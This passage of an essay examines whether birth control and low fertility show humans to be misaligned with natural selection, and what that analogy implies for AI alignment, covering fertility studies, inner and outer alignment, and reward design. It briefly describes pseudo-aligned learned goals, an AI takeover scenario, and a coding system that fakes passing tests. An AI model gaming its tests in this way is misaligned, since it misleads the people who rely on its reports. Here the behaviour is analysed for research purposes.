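How our ancestors weighed having another child depended on how much of a burden children were. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and may feed them well into their teens. Farmers can put a child to work much earlier, and farming women tend to have larger families. Hanson has suggested that as societies grow rich, they return to a way of life more like that of foragers. If he is right, modern parents may be responding to the burden of children much as their distant ancestors did, and contraception may only have given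 them a less painful way to do so.

Defenders of the example can accept nearly all of this, because they claim only that the same drives now have different results. They can also point out that our foraging ancestors must have at least replaced themselves over the long run, or nobody would be here. Two thirds of people now live in countries with too few births to replace the population.

European history also supports the critics. Birth rates began to fall in France before 1800 and in most of western Europe before 1900. By the 1930s, women in England were having about two children each, though the first contraceptive pill did not go on sale until 1960. Couples relied on withdrawal, abstinence, abortion and, later, rubber condoms. These methods are less reliable than modern ones and some are unpleasant, so people must have wanted smaller families fairly strongly.

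In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), Lant Pritchett, an economist then at the World Bank, compared fertility rates across developing countries with the number of children that women there said they wanted. Differences in the number wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in fertility. After he allowed for them, the availability of contraceptives explained very little more.

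This result could be misleading for two reasons. Mothers may say they wanted as many children as they have because they would not call any of them a mistake. Women may also want fewer children partly because contraceptives have made small families possible, in which case contraception affects fertility by changing how many children women want. Pritchett tried to allow for both problems, for example by using women's answers about whether they wanted another child, which do not require a mother to say that any child she already has was unwanted. His estimates hardly changed.

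But supplying contraceptives can lower fertility where they are hard to get. From 1977, health workers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, brought contraceptives to women's homes in about half of 141 villages. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, estimate that within five years fertility in those villages was about 15 percent lower than in the others. That effect is substantial, but much smaller than the worldwide fall from 5 births per woman to 2.2.

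Contraception still matters to people who want small families, and Pritchett's result doesn't contradict this. A woman who wants two children may be fertile for thirty years. Without contraception, she would have to give up sex for most of that time or end many pregnancies. Contraception lets her have sex and still have the family she wants, so the popular version is correct in this respect. But contraception doesn't explain why she wants two children rather than seven, and that preference appears to account for most of the fall in births.

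### Wanting children and wanting descendants

Most people want children. Neal and Neal (2022) found that about 22 percent of adults in a Michigan survey neither had children nor wanted them. Critics of the contraception example infer that the other 78 percent have or want children, which is a slight overstatement because some of them were undecided. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which most people's ideal was two or three children. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they would like, or none. UN DESA also reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and remain childless more often than they intended.

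Some of the shortfall in births comes from people who can't have the children they want, perhaps because housing is expensive or they haven't found a partner. Critics think this makes contraception a poor example of a goal that failed to carry over to new conditions, since modern parents want children and care for them, as ancestral parents did.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that wanting children is still far from wanting to spread one's genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people compete hard for promotions and places at famous universities but show little interest in becoming sperm or egg donors, and that the banks have to pay those who do. A man who cared above all about inclusive fitness ought to be willing to pay to donate sperm, since he could have dozens of children whom other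 people would feed, house and educate. They add that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children.

The comparison works better for sperm than for eggs. Donating eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation, so a woman might want payment even if she liked the idea of more descendants. Opportunities to donate sperm are also limited, because many sperm banks reject most applicants and cap the number of families that can use one donor. But places at famous universities are scarce too, and people respond by competing harder for them. The lack of similar competition to become a sperm donor is good evidence that few men put a high value on biological offspring they will never meet.

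Men can want children and still have no interest in donating sperm. People want to have a child and bring it up. This usually spreads their genes, but most people are not interested in spreading their genes without bringing up a child. Our ancestors could hardly have had children without a pregnancy and usually a family around it, so there was no selection pressure for a drive to produce anonymous offspring.

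Yudkowsky and Soares separate the wish for children from the wish to pass on genes by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with some other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that nearly everyone would use the treatment once it was cheap and had proved reliable. If so, parents would give up passing on any of their genes for the sake of their children's health.

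This is a prediction about a technology that does not exist, and readers will disagree about how people would react. Present behaviour is mixed evidence. Some parents adopt, or use donated eggs or sperm, and love the resulting children as their own. But many couples go through several rounds of expensive and exhausting fertility treatment before they consider a donor, so a genetic connection evidently matters to them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may really care about their genes, but suspect that some people who try to have as many descendants as possible mostly enjoy the competition and would compete just as hard over children without DNA.

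Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same lesson for AI from contraception as from sucralose, that a system might invent a substitute for kindness that no human would recognise as kind. Critics draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. Selection favoured caring about one's children, and people still care about them after enormous changes in technology. People who choose not to have children usually do so because they also care about other things, and selection favoured caring about many of those too. On this reading, an AI that had learned to care about people and had no strong competing goals might keep caring about them more reliably than people keep having children.

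Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the wish for children with different things. It is a fairly loose proxy for a wish for inclusive fitness, but it has hardly changed from the parental care that selection produced in our ancestors.

### Whether small families leave more descendants

Contraception might also fail as an example if people who have few children end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, because having few children would then increase modern parents' fitness.

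The idea comes from the ornithologist David Lack, who asked in the 1940s why birds do not lay more eggs than they do. His answer was that parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so every additional chick leaves less for the others. Suppose that each chick's chance of surviving is 1 minus 0.1 for every egg in the nest. A pair that lays $n$ eggs will then have

$$n(1 - 0.1n)$$

surviving chicks on average. Two eggs give 1.6 survivors, four give 2.4, and five give 2.5. With a sixth egg the number falls back to 2.4, and a pair that lays ten loses the whole brood. A bird that lays five eggs leaves more offspring than one that lays eight, and selection favours the smaller clutch.

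The same reasoning can apply to infanticide among foragers. Suppose a woman with a toddler gives birth in a bad season. If she tries to raise both children, each has a 40 percent chance of surviving, for an average of 0.8 survivors. If she abandons the baby, the toddler's chance rises to 90 percent, and she can become pregnant again sooner. Abandoning the baby can therefore leave her with more descendants, however terrible it is for her, so cases like those of the Ache and the Ayoreo aren't by themselves evidence that people act against their fitness.

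Lack's argument is harder to apply to a rich country, where nearly all children survive whether they have one sibling or five. For it to hold there, having more children would have to lead to fewer grandchildren for some other reason. Parents with fewer children can give each one more attention, schooling and money, and perhaps those children find partners more easily and can afford more children of their own. But the effect would have to be very large. If a couple has four children who each have two, the couple has eight grandchildren. A couple with two children can match that only if each child has four.

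In *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, using a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but men with more children still had more grandchildren. Most men had far fewer children than would have given them the most grandchildren.

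A study that counts only grandchildren might stop too early, since the benefits of wealth could take longer to appear. *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses Swedish records to follow the descendants of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, over four generations in all. People who had few children did not have more descendants in the long run, but their descendants did better at school and earned more, and this advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. The number of children people had was a good predictor of how many descendants they had later.

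One reasonable objection to these studies is that both counted only direct descendants. A childless woman could in principle pass on her genes indirectly by helping her sister have more children. But to make up for having no children instead of two, she would have to help add four nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have lived, and few modern families have even four children in total.

The other objection is that the four Swedish generations included no famine. Boone and Kessler (1999), in *More Status or More Children?*, suggested that high-status families may have gained an advantage by surviving rare disasters that killed many others. Suppose one family has four children in each generation, and another has two and uses its savings to secure better land. After three generations, the first has 64 descendants and the second has 8. If a famine then kills nine in ten of the first family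 and one in ten of the second, about 6 of the first and 7 of the second survive. A preference for status over numbers could have evolved this way, but only if disasters were frequent and very unequal in their effects. This would explain where the preference came from, but it would not make small families a good strategy in present-day Sweden.

On present evidence, most people in rich countries have far fewer children than would give them the most descendants, even though the average number of surviving children is roughly what it was for most of prehistory. Human populations grew very slowly then, so women must have averaged only a little over two surviving children. Disease and hunger used to keep the number down, but now parents mostly limit it themselves, in conditions where they could raise many more.

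Kaplan and colleagues offered an explanation of why modern parents have small families. Among foragers, extra help and teaching improve a child's prospects up to a point and then make little further difference, so a parent does better to have another child. In a modern economy, the benefits hardly level off, since each additional year of school or university usually raises what a child will earn. If natural selection gave parents a tendency to invest in each child for as long as it improves the child's prospects, that tendency would once have led them to raise several well-fed children and now leads them to raise one or two and educate them for longer. The proxy goal behind small modern families may be the wish to see one's children do well, more than the wish for sex.

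## Whether natural selection has a standard that humans could meet

Natural selection has no threshold for how many descendants, or how large a population, would count as success. Writers on alignment often infer that humans have failed by its standard because most people in rich countries leave far fewer descendants than they could. Other writers infer from a population of eight billion that humans have succeeded brilliantly. Both conclusions assume that some number would be enough.

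### A ranking with no pass mark

Selection depends on how many offspring an individual leaves compared with others in the same population. A woman who raises four children has a relative fitness of 2 if the population average is two, and her genes become more common. If the average is eight, her relative fitness is 0.5 and her genes become rarer. A bigger reproductive advantage makes a variant spread faster, however large its advantage already is.

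A satisfaction threshold is the level of a quantity at which a goal counts as met. Someone who wants two children has one, and so does a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Natural selection has no such threshold, so anyone who says that humans failed or succeeded has to take one from somewhere else.

One possible standard is spreading one's genes as much as possible, but every organism fails to meet it. A man who fathers 300 children through a sperm bank has fewer than one who fathers 600, and the second man could also have persuaded his brothers to donate. Oaks and herrings also leave fewer descendants than the best conceivable organism would in their place. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, makes a similar point in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with the forum writer TekhneMakre. He says that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce.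 Selection works through such differences, so we learn little about humans from the fact that many of them leave few descendants.

TekhneMakre answers that we should compare people with what they could obviously have done just by trying. A salmon that a bear catches on the way upstream would not have left more young by wanting them more, but many people who choose to have no children could easily have had some. This standard is not trivial, because the salmon meets it and many people do not. However, it tests what an individual was trying to do, and the number of descendants is only evidence of that.

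The lack of a threshold also undermines claims of success. Natural selection has no target population size. It favoured whichever variants left more descendants than the others when there were a million humans, and it still does now that there are eight billion.

In the discussion below Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a critic guessed that the future would contain about 1 percent of what selection would "value" most. Cannell did not think this would be a failure. He replied that the maximum is nearly unbounded, and that nobody says the world's richest people have failed at being wealthy because they have $100 billion when the most anyone could have is perhaps $100 trillion. On those figures, they have 0.1 percent of the maximum. This is a good reason not to use the maximum as the threshold for success. But we call these people rich because they have more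 than other people, so the standard is again a ranking.

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 forum post, thinks humans produce babies at a rate well above chance and well below the optimum. The commenter adds that whether this counts as "aligned" or "misaligned" seems to be a matter of interpretation.

### Cannell's claim that evolution solved alignment

Cannell offers a standard by which humans have done extremely well. He scores a species by the number of copies of its genes, on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He says humans score more than 10,000, which is about right if we compare eight billion people with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

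Cannell sets the threshold for failure at a score near zero, which in practice means extinction. He takes this threshold from the debate about AI, where the fear is that a misaligned system will kill everyone. The counterpart in biology would be a species that becomes intelligent, loses interest in reproducing and dies out. Humans became intelligent and multiplied, so he considers them a case of successful alignment.

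It makes sense to set the threshold at extinction, the outcome that people fear from AI, but every living species passes that test, just as every species fails when compared with the maximum. Cannell says that a few million surviving humans would still be a partial success. Someone who hopes for a good future with AI, not only survival, needs a higher threshold.

Cannell argues that the test could have had the opposite result. If intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find traces of earlier civilisations, such as the ruins of cities built by ancestors of elephants. However, a participant in the discussion pointed out that archaeologists could also have found no such traces because human-like intelligence hardly ever evolves. Humans would then be the only case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if they had gone extinct, as Cannell acknowledges.

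He also thinks critics look at the wrong level when they point out that people use condoms or do not think about their genes, because these are details of individual minds and success should be measured across the species. On his account, selection gave humans many overlapping motives, so reproduction continues even if several of them fail in many people. He thinks some people have always cared about something close to inclusive fitness, citing the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply.

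This argument supports optimism about AI only under certain conditions. Cannell expects many AI systems with somewhat different goals. If each is at least slightly aligned with humans, their differences may cancel out, much as people's do. He thinks the analogy with a whole species would fail if the first very capable system suddenly took over the world. He compares that case to a single medieval person gaining magical power over everything. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on inclusive fitness, and agrees that this leaves a high risk of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares fear roughly this kind of takeover, so much of their disagreement with Cannell is about how AI will develop.

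### A gene that spreads while its population shrinks

TekhneMakre's main objection to Cannell is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, whether or not their total number of copies increases.

Yudkowsky made a related point in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He wrote that what matters is shared variation within a population that interbreeds, not the number of shared genes, since chimpanzees share 95 percent of ours. A childless surgeon who saved the lives of a thousand unrelated children would greatly increase the number of copies of human genes. But the children would be no more likely than anyone else to carry the variants that distinguish her from other people, so she would do almost nothing to make those variants more common.

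TekhneMakre describes a gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes every animal in the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Selection can spread such a gene through the whole population even if this leads to extinction.

Invented numbers show how. Suppose that each animal has one parent and that $p$ is the gene's share of the population. An animal without the gene leaves $1.2 - 0.4p$ young, and a carrier leaves 1.1 times as many. When the gene is very rare, the others leave almost 1.2 young each and the population grows. When every animal carries the gene, each leaves

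$$1.1 \times (1.2 - 0.4) = 0.88$$

young, and the population shrinks by 12 percent in each generation.

Suppose there are 10,000 animals and half of them carry the gene. Non-carriers leave an average of 1 offspring each and carriers leave 1.1, so the gene's share rises to 52.4 percent in the next generation. It keeps rising because carriers keep their 10 percent advantage.

| Generation | Share of carriers | Population | Carriers |
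|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 7 | 66% | about 12,060 | about 7,970 |
| 20 | 87% | about 7,140 | about 6,220 |
| 40 | 98% | about 920 | about 900 |

By generation 95, the expected population is less than one animal. A mutation that removed the gene would not rescue the population. A single animal without the gene would leave 0.8 young, compared with 0.88 for the carriers around it, so its line would disappear faster than theirs.

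Plants may fall into a milder form of this trap when they compete for light. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take more of the water and nutrients, so trunks become more common. Once all the plants have trunks, they shade one another, and each has less energy left for fruit than the original bushes had.

The invented gene is a complete success by relative frequency, but by number of copies it does well for eleven generations and then badly. One participant in the discussion thought such cases showed that relative frequency must be the wrong standard. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten but ended up in all ten would have the highest possible score, and the score would no longer mean anything if the species then died out. TekhneMakre's side replied that this counts extinction as a failure by selection's own standard, when selection does not try to avoid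 extinction or anything else.

Cannell's better reply is that selection also acts on groups. Suppose the animals live in ten separate valleys and the gene appears in one of them. That valley empties, and animals from the other nine eventually resettle it. The gene has lost because it reduced the population. But this works only if animals rarely move between valleys, since one carrier that wanders into a new valley can start the same process there. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between groups exists but thinks the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans happened within populations.

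TekhneMakre also accepts that the two standards can coincide for a while. When a species has just reached an empty continent, genes that leave more copies usually gain a larger share. Once the continent is full, one lineage can grow only if another shrinks.

Even relative frequency does not give an organism a single standard, because genes in the same body can conflict. An ordinary gene variant inherited from one parent passes to about half of the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half, sometimes nearly all. If it reached all of them, it could reduce its carriers' number of offspring by 40 percent and still spread, because the remaining 60 percent would all carry it, and an ordinary variant reaches only half of a full family. Other genes in the same animal would be passed on less often as a result and would spread better if they suppressed the drive, so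 the animal could not serve all of its genes at once.

TekhneMakre suspects that Cannell chose his standard to fit the result. If people can take an extreme outcome of a search and declare that it was the search's goal, misalignment becomes impossible by definition. The accusation is not entirely fair, since Cannell does describe an outcome that would have counted as failure. But his standard is a poor guide to which genes spread, as the shrinking population shows.

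### Continued existence and selected traits

Some writers think of selection very broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist, including things that copy themselves, rocks that last and ideas that people remember. By this standard, humans are doing well, and they might do much better by settling other planets or might destroy themselves. But the broader the standard, the less it explains about human minds, because it applies equally to boulders, and it makes no sense to ask whether a boulder has kept to the goal that produced it.

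Writers at the opposite extreme count only the particular traits that selection favoured as its real targets. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. The favoured trait can change. Selection favoured pale moths in clean woods, then dark moths when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones again after the air improved. Some bacteria produce a poison along with an antidote that protects them, which helps while their neighbours are vulnerable. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the poison wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too, and eventually every cell is vulnerable and the poison is useful again.

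People then look much more faithful to what selection favoured, since they still care for their children, feel jealous, seek status and enjoy sex.

The forum writer leogao, replying to Kaj Sotala's post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, agrees that calling inclusive fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy. Leogao argues that the changes in moth colour followed whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, rather than being random. If a breeder likes pale moths, that taste comes first and causes pale moths to have more offspring, whereas in the wild, reproduction explains why one colour replaced the other.

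Both descriptions are useful, but for different purposes. Predicting the next change in moth colour requires knowing about reproduction, because a list of previously favoured colours would not help. Someone who knows about parental care can predict what a parent will do when the baby cries without considering fitness.

### Traits and the molecules that carry them

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people who say humans neglect their genes confuse two meanings of "gene". A gene can be a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever carries it, and selection acts on the unit of heredity.

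Selection does not generally favour making more copies of a DNA molecule. If it did, we would expect bodies to be full of spare DNA, since an animal could easily store several extra copies of its genome in each cell. Animals do not do this, and some even remove DNA where it is of no use, as in human red blood cells, which have no nucleus. Extra copies in a cell do not help an animal have more offspring, so a tendency to make them does not spread. According to the post, exceptions include viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome.

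The post concludes that humans are "somewhat aligned" by the standard of inherited traits, because most people want there to be future people who resemble them. More speculatively, it suggests that a stronger wish for children might have left fewer people alive today, because people with other interests built industrial civilisation, after which the population grew enormously. In the comments, the post's author argues that selection could have made humans keener on babies but did not, so a stronger drive must have had disadvantages.

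That may be true of the ancestral environment. But a stronger drive might not have those drawbacks now, because human drives evolved before there were clinics and supermarkets. Another commenter doubted that anyone could test the claim about industry, and it is hard to see how one would measure the population of a world where people had always had a different drive.

### Replacing children's DNA

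In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that would replace all of a child's DNA with other machinery. They expect most parents to welcome it, so they conclude that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about "genes, specifically".

The 2026 post replies that passing on genes amounts to passing on traits. Selection has never favoured parents who insist on DNA over parents who accept a substitute, because no substitute existed. A parent who accepts a substitute that works equally well may have given up nothing that selection ever favoured.

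Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the new machinery works, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. If it recorded the child's inherited traits and passed them on to grandchildren, heredity would continue in another material, and so could natural selection. If the machinery were instead a standard product, identical in everyone, and factories made the next generation, grandchildren would inherit nothing specific to their grandparents. Parents who accepted that version would be giving up their inherited traits as well as the molecules.

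A more revealing offer would keep the DNA but change the traits it encodes. Suppose a treatment made a baby healthy for life, but the child would grow up with the looks, talents and temperament of a stranger's family. Some parents would surely accept, but many would hesitate far more than they would over replacing DNA with another molecule that made no visible difference. If so, people care somewhat about passing on their traits and hardly at all about which molecule carries them.

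The 2026 post's distinction between traits and molecules is a good answer to the DNA experiment, but it does not explain why so few men want to donate sperm, since a donor passes on his traits as well as his DNA. Their lack of interest still counts against the idea that men want to spread their traits as widely as possible.

### One history and several scores

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the history of life so far fits several descriptions of natural selection equally well. The process could be rewarding copies of literal DNA, copies of DNA or an accurate simulation of it, or copies of anything that works like DNA. We would expect exactly the same history in each case, so we cannot use it to determine which description is correct. If people one day replace their DNA or move their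 minds into computers, the same future will score highly under some of the descriptions and zero under others.

| Standard | People today | A future in which children have no DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency of a person's gene variants | Most people do far less than they could | No score once nobody carries the variants |
| Copies of human DNA | Very high | Zero |
| Continued existence | High so far | High |
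| Particular traits that selection favoured | Mostly still present | Mostly still present |
| Inherited traits, whatever carries them | Fairly high | High only if the new machinery passes them on |

Byrnes thinks people should ask which description of natural selection most resembles the situation of programmers training a powerful AI, and argue from that description. He sees no point in searching for natural selection's one true essence. He thinks no description is close enough to teach us much, though he finds the human case useful against the claim that a trained system must end up wanting its reward.

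### Whether a training objective has a pass mark

The objection about thresholds would also apply to AI if a training objective only ranked one set of weights above another. In one sense that is all it does, because gradient descent responds to differences in the loss, not to whether the loss is good enough. In the earlier example of a program that prices flats, the loss was $(w-3)^2$, with a slope of $2(w-3)$. If an engineer adds 100 to the loss, every score becomes much worse, but the slope doesn't change, so gradient descent takes exactly the same steps.

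But the engineer can decide what loss is good enough for the customers, perhaps anything below 0.01. Each step reduces the distance between $w$ and 3 by a fifth, so if $w$ starts at 1, the engineer can stop after 14 steps. The engineer also knows how much the loss could still improve, because it can't go below zero. Selection has no engineer to set a standard, and nobody knows the largest number of descendants that a human could leave.

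So the objection is much stronger against verdicts on humans than against verdicts on AI. It makes no sense to ask whether natural selection is content with eight billion people, but people can say whether they are content with what an AI system does. They might disagree about exactly which outcomes are acceptable, and developers may change the objective along the way, but nearly everyone would agree that human extinction is unacceptable.

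In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, and that it is nonsense to ask whether it would have preferred many descendants or many copies of the genome. This does not reassure him, because he thinks people would not particularly care even if evolution could tell them it had wanted them to keep their genes. He expects an AI to be just as indifferent to what its makers intended, however clearly they could state it.

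### Motives instead of scores

By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer says that humans are misaligned with evolution. Misalignment in the ordinary sense requires two agents with goals, and evolution is not an agent and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre proposes the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Applying this term requires no threshold, only a comparison between what the process selected for and what the agent pursues.

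Soares is also talking about motives. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that would serve your fitness better, without making you less attractive to partners. A person who cared above all about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. In a harsher version, you would die at once, and something made from your atoms would devote itself to spreading your genes. This would be a wonderful offer by the standard of inclusive fitness, but most people would find it horrible.

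Cannell replies that nobody should have expected people to calculate their fitness. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks people who pursued a mixture of proxy goals would leave more descendants than people who tried to reason everything out. He adds that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and relatives wanted inclusive fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had the concept. This is largely the account of drives that defenders of the argument already accept. In explaining why people have motives other than fitness, Cannell agrees that they have them.

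A claim about motives avoids the question of how many descendants are enough, but it still depends on how we describe what selection favoured. Hardly anyone pursues inclusive fitness, though most parents look after their children every day, which selection also favoured.

It is also less informative about outcomes. Byrnes agrees with Cannell that humans have so far been far from a catastrophic failure at spreading their genes, but insists that people don't generally aim to spread them. Both can be true because an agent with other goals can still produce much of what a process selected for. The strong form of the argument also has to establish whether the agent will keep doing so.

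TekhneMakre thinks the growth of the human population is weak evidence here. Technology gives people power to do almost anything they want, and for now one result is more people. Similarly, a treasurer who plans to rob a company may first make it richer. TekhneMakre would judge what people really want by what they do once they no longer need to pursue power for other ends. But the population grew largely because far fewer children died, and parents had always wanted their children to live. That drive, which selection had favoured, went on producing more descendants when people gained new powers.

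Cannell objects to any argument from what humans might do later, saying it would be circular to predict that humans will abandon their genes and then count the prediction as evidence of misalignment. A participant answered that if researchers looked inside an AI and found it plotting to kill them, they would have good evidence while they were still alive. Cannell agreed that an observed mental state is evidence, unlike a forecast. As a human example, the participant cited transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human biology) who say they would leave their bodies at the first opportunity. Cannell doubts that most transhumanists want biological life to end. Another participant said that nearly everyone whose opinion they knew would like to leave biology behind, but admitted that this group might represent people who work on AI better than it represents humanity.

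## Which part of AI training corresponds to natural selection

People who agree that humans have motives other than fitness can still disagree about what AI developers should learn from this. Natural selection shaped human genes over many thousands of generations, and lifetime learning shapes the brain those genes build. AI developers first write code, including the training objective, and then run it, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights. Selection might correspond to running the code or to writing it, and contraception illustrates a different kind of failure in each case. Some critics think selection corresponds to something less important than either, and that contraception therefore illustrates very little.

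### Selection as training

Hubinger and colleagues compare selection to the training run itself.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Objective | Inclusive fitness | The training objective |
| Product | A human brain | A trained network |
| Learned goals | Drives and values | Whatever goals the network ends up with |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself is trying to do, if anything. A designer chose a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. Most organisms, such as plants, also just follow rules that selection favoured, whereas human brains search among plans. Once training has finished, the actions of an AI system that searches among plans depend on its own objective, not on the training objective.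 Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agreed on the training data but disagree in other situations.

On this reading, contraception is a failure of inner alignment, like that of the maze agent that heads for red objects after the doors have turned blue. The human case can't include a failure of outer alignment, because natural selection had no programmers whose intentions its objective could fail to match.

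A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends this comparison against the complaint that evolution has no goals by pointing out that gradient descent has none either. The commenter compares the people who start a training run to an imaginary alien who put the first self-copying molecule on Earth four billion years ago.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that selection never adjusts a brain. Gradient descent changes the weights of the same network that later acts. Selection changes how common genes are, the genes influence how a brain grows and learns, and everything the brain has learned is lost at death unless it has been taught to someone else. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* therefore describes the product of evolution as a phenotype, a heritable type of body and behaviour, whereas a training run produces one particular AI. To make every adult want inclusive fitness,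 selection would have had to find genes that reliably produce this abstract goal in any upbringing, which is impossible according to the post. Brains that want fitness above all could still exist even if no set of genes reliably grows them, so selection's failure would be very weak evidence that developers will fail when they adjust a network directly.

The post claims this is impossible but doesn't show it, and genes do reliably produce some fairly specific motives, such as the wish to comfort a crying baby. But the post is right that selection influenced adult goals much less directly than gradient descent influences a network's weights.

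In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes doubts that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the way this comparison assumes. He argues that the comparison requires an automatic outer process that does most of the design work and produces an inner system that is intelligent without further help. Humans meet both conditions because natural selection designed the brain from scratch, and a person can work through a hard question without any further evolution.

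Byrnes expects engineers to design the crucial learning algorithm themselves, much as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds instead of breeding generations of flying machines. He thinks automatic search is good at producing programs that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as an image classifier, which has to capture countless details about the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rely on a few general principles, and one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying millions of them is impractical.

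Byrnes concedes a partial exception. Gradient descent gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the ability to learn things, in a sense, in its earlier layers and apply them in later ones. He did not think this ability would be enough for AGI. Anyone who expects language models to become AGI mainly through abilities like this has more reason to compare natural selection with training.

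### Selection as designer

Byrnes prefers an analogy he calls "genome = code". In this analogy, the genome corresponds to the code for training and running an AI, lifetime learning corresponds to the training run, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. Engineers play the role of evolution because they write the code.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Natural selection | Engineers |
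| Optimiser | Lifetime learning | Gradient descent |
| Objective | The reward system | The written training objective |
| Product | An adult's brain | A trained network |
| Learned goals | An adult's values | The network's goals |

This analogy relies on a theory of the brain that Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like a network with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the reward signals that shape the learning. For example, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, whatever a person has learned. Neuroscientists would have to work out exactly where the division lies, but some division is hard to avoid, because a brain that learns from reward needs something to determine what counts as rewarding.

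The analogy allows for two kinds of alignment failure. In the January 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter in his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes defines outer alignment as the match between the designer's intentions and the reward function, the code that issues rewards. He defines inner alignment as the match between those rewards and the value function, the system's learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring.

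Contraceptive sex is then mainly a failure of outer alignment. The reward system responds to touch, attraction and orgasm, but not to whether an egg has been fertilised, so a couple using an implant get the same reward as a couple trying for a baby. The first couple have learned the objective well, but it doesn't include having children. Byrnes gives an AI example of the same kind of failure in *Reward Function Design*. A coding system that earns points for passing tests can replace the tests with a line of code that always reports success, and so get the points without producing a working program.

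Genes can only build in rewards for things that a fairly simple circuit can detect. In Byrnes's example, such a circuit can react to a large spider in a person's field of view, but no comparable circuit can directly detect that the person has good reason to believe there is a spider behind the sofa. He thinks the brain partly solves this problem by generalising from situations that trigger the simple circuit to situations with similar associations. Conception is even better hidden than the spider, since neither partner can see any sign of it for weeks.

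Byrnes's example of an inner failure is people's avoidance of addictive drugs. Someone who has never taken heroin would find it intensely rewarding, but refuses it for fear of addiction. The learned value function gives a low score to a plan that the reward function would score highly. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when an opioid addict takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This seems wise to the person doing it, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function and must predict what the system will do.

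Family decisions can show the same gap. A woman of twenty may decide never to have children because she wants to travel and work, although she would find a baby deeply rewarding. Her capacity for that reward evolved by natural selection, but her learned values keep her from ever experiencing it. Her decision departs from her own reward system as well as from inclusive fitness. If she would find a baby tiresome, her values match her rewards, and only the outer gap between her rewards and inclusive fitness remains.

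### A search for the best internal reward

If natural selection acts as a designer, we might expect it to build reward systems that reward inclusive fitness as directly as possible. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tests whether a reward that copies fitness gives a learning agent the highest fitness.

They kept two scores apart. The fitness function $F$ scores an agent's whole life from outside. The reward function $r$ scores the agent's state at each moment, and the agent learns from nothing else. The best reward function is

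$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \operatorname{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from $r$ in a randomly chosen environment. So $r^*$ is whichever reward produces learners with the highest average fitness, and nothing in the definition requires it to resemble $F$.

In the first experiment, a simulated agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout a life. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 10 percent at each step.

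Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that give one value, between −1 and 1, to each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried all 3,240 of the functions on their list, simulated many lives with each, and compared the average fitness. The best one gave these rewards:
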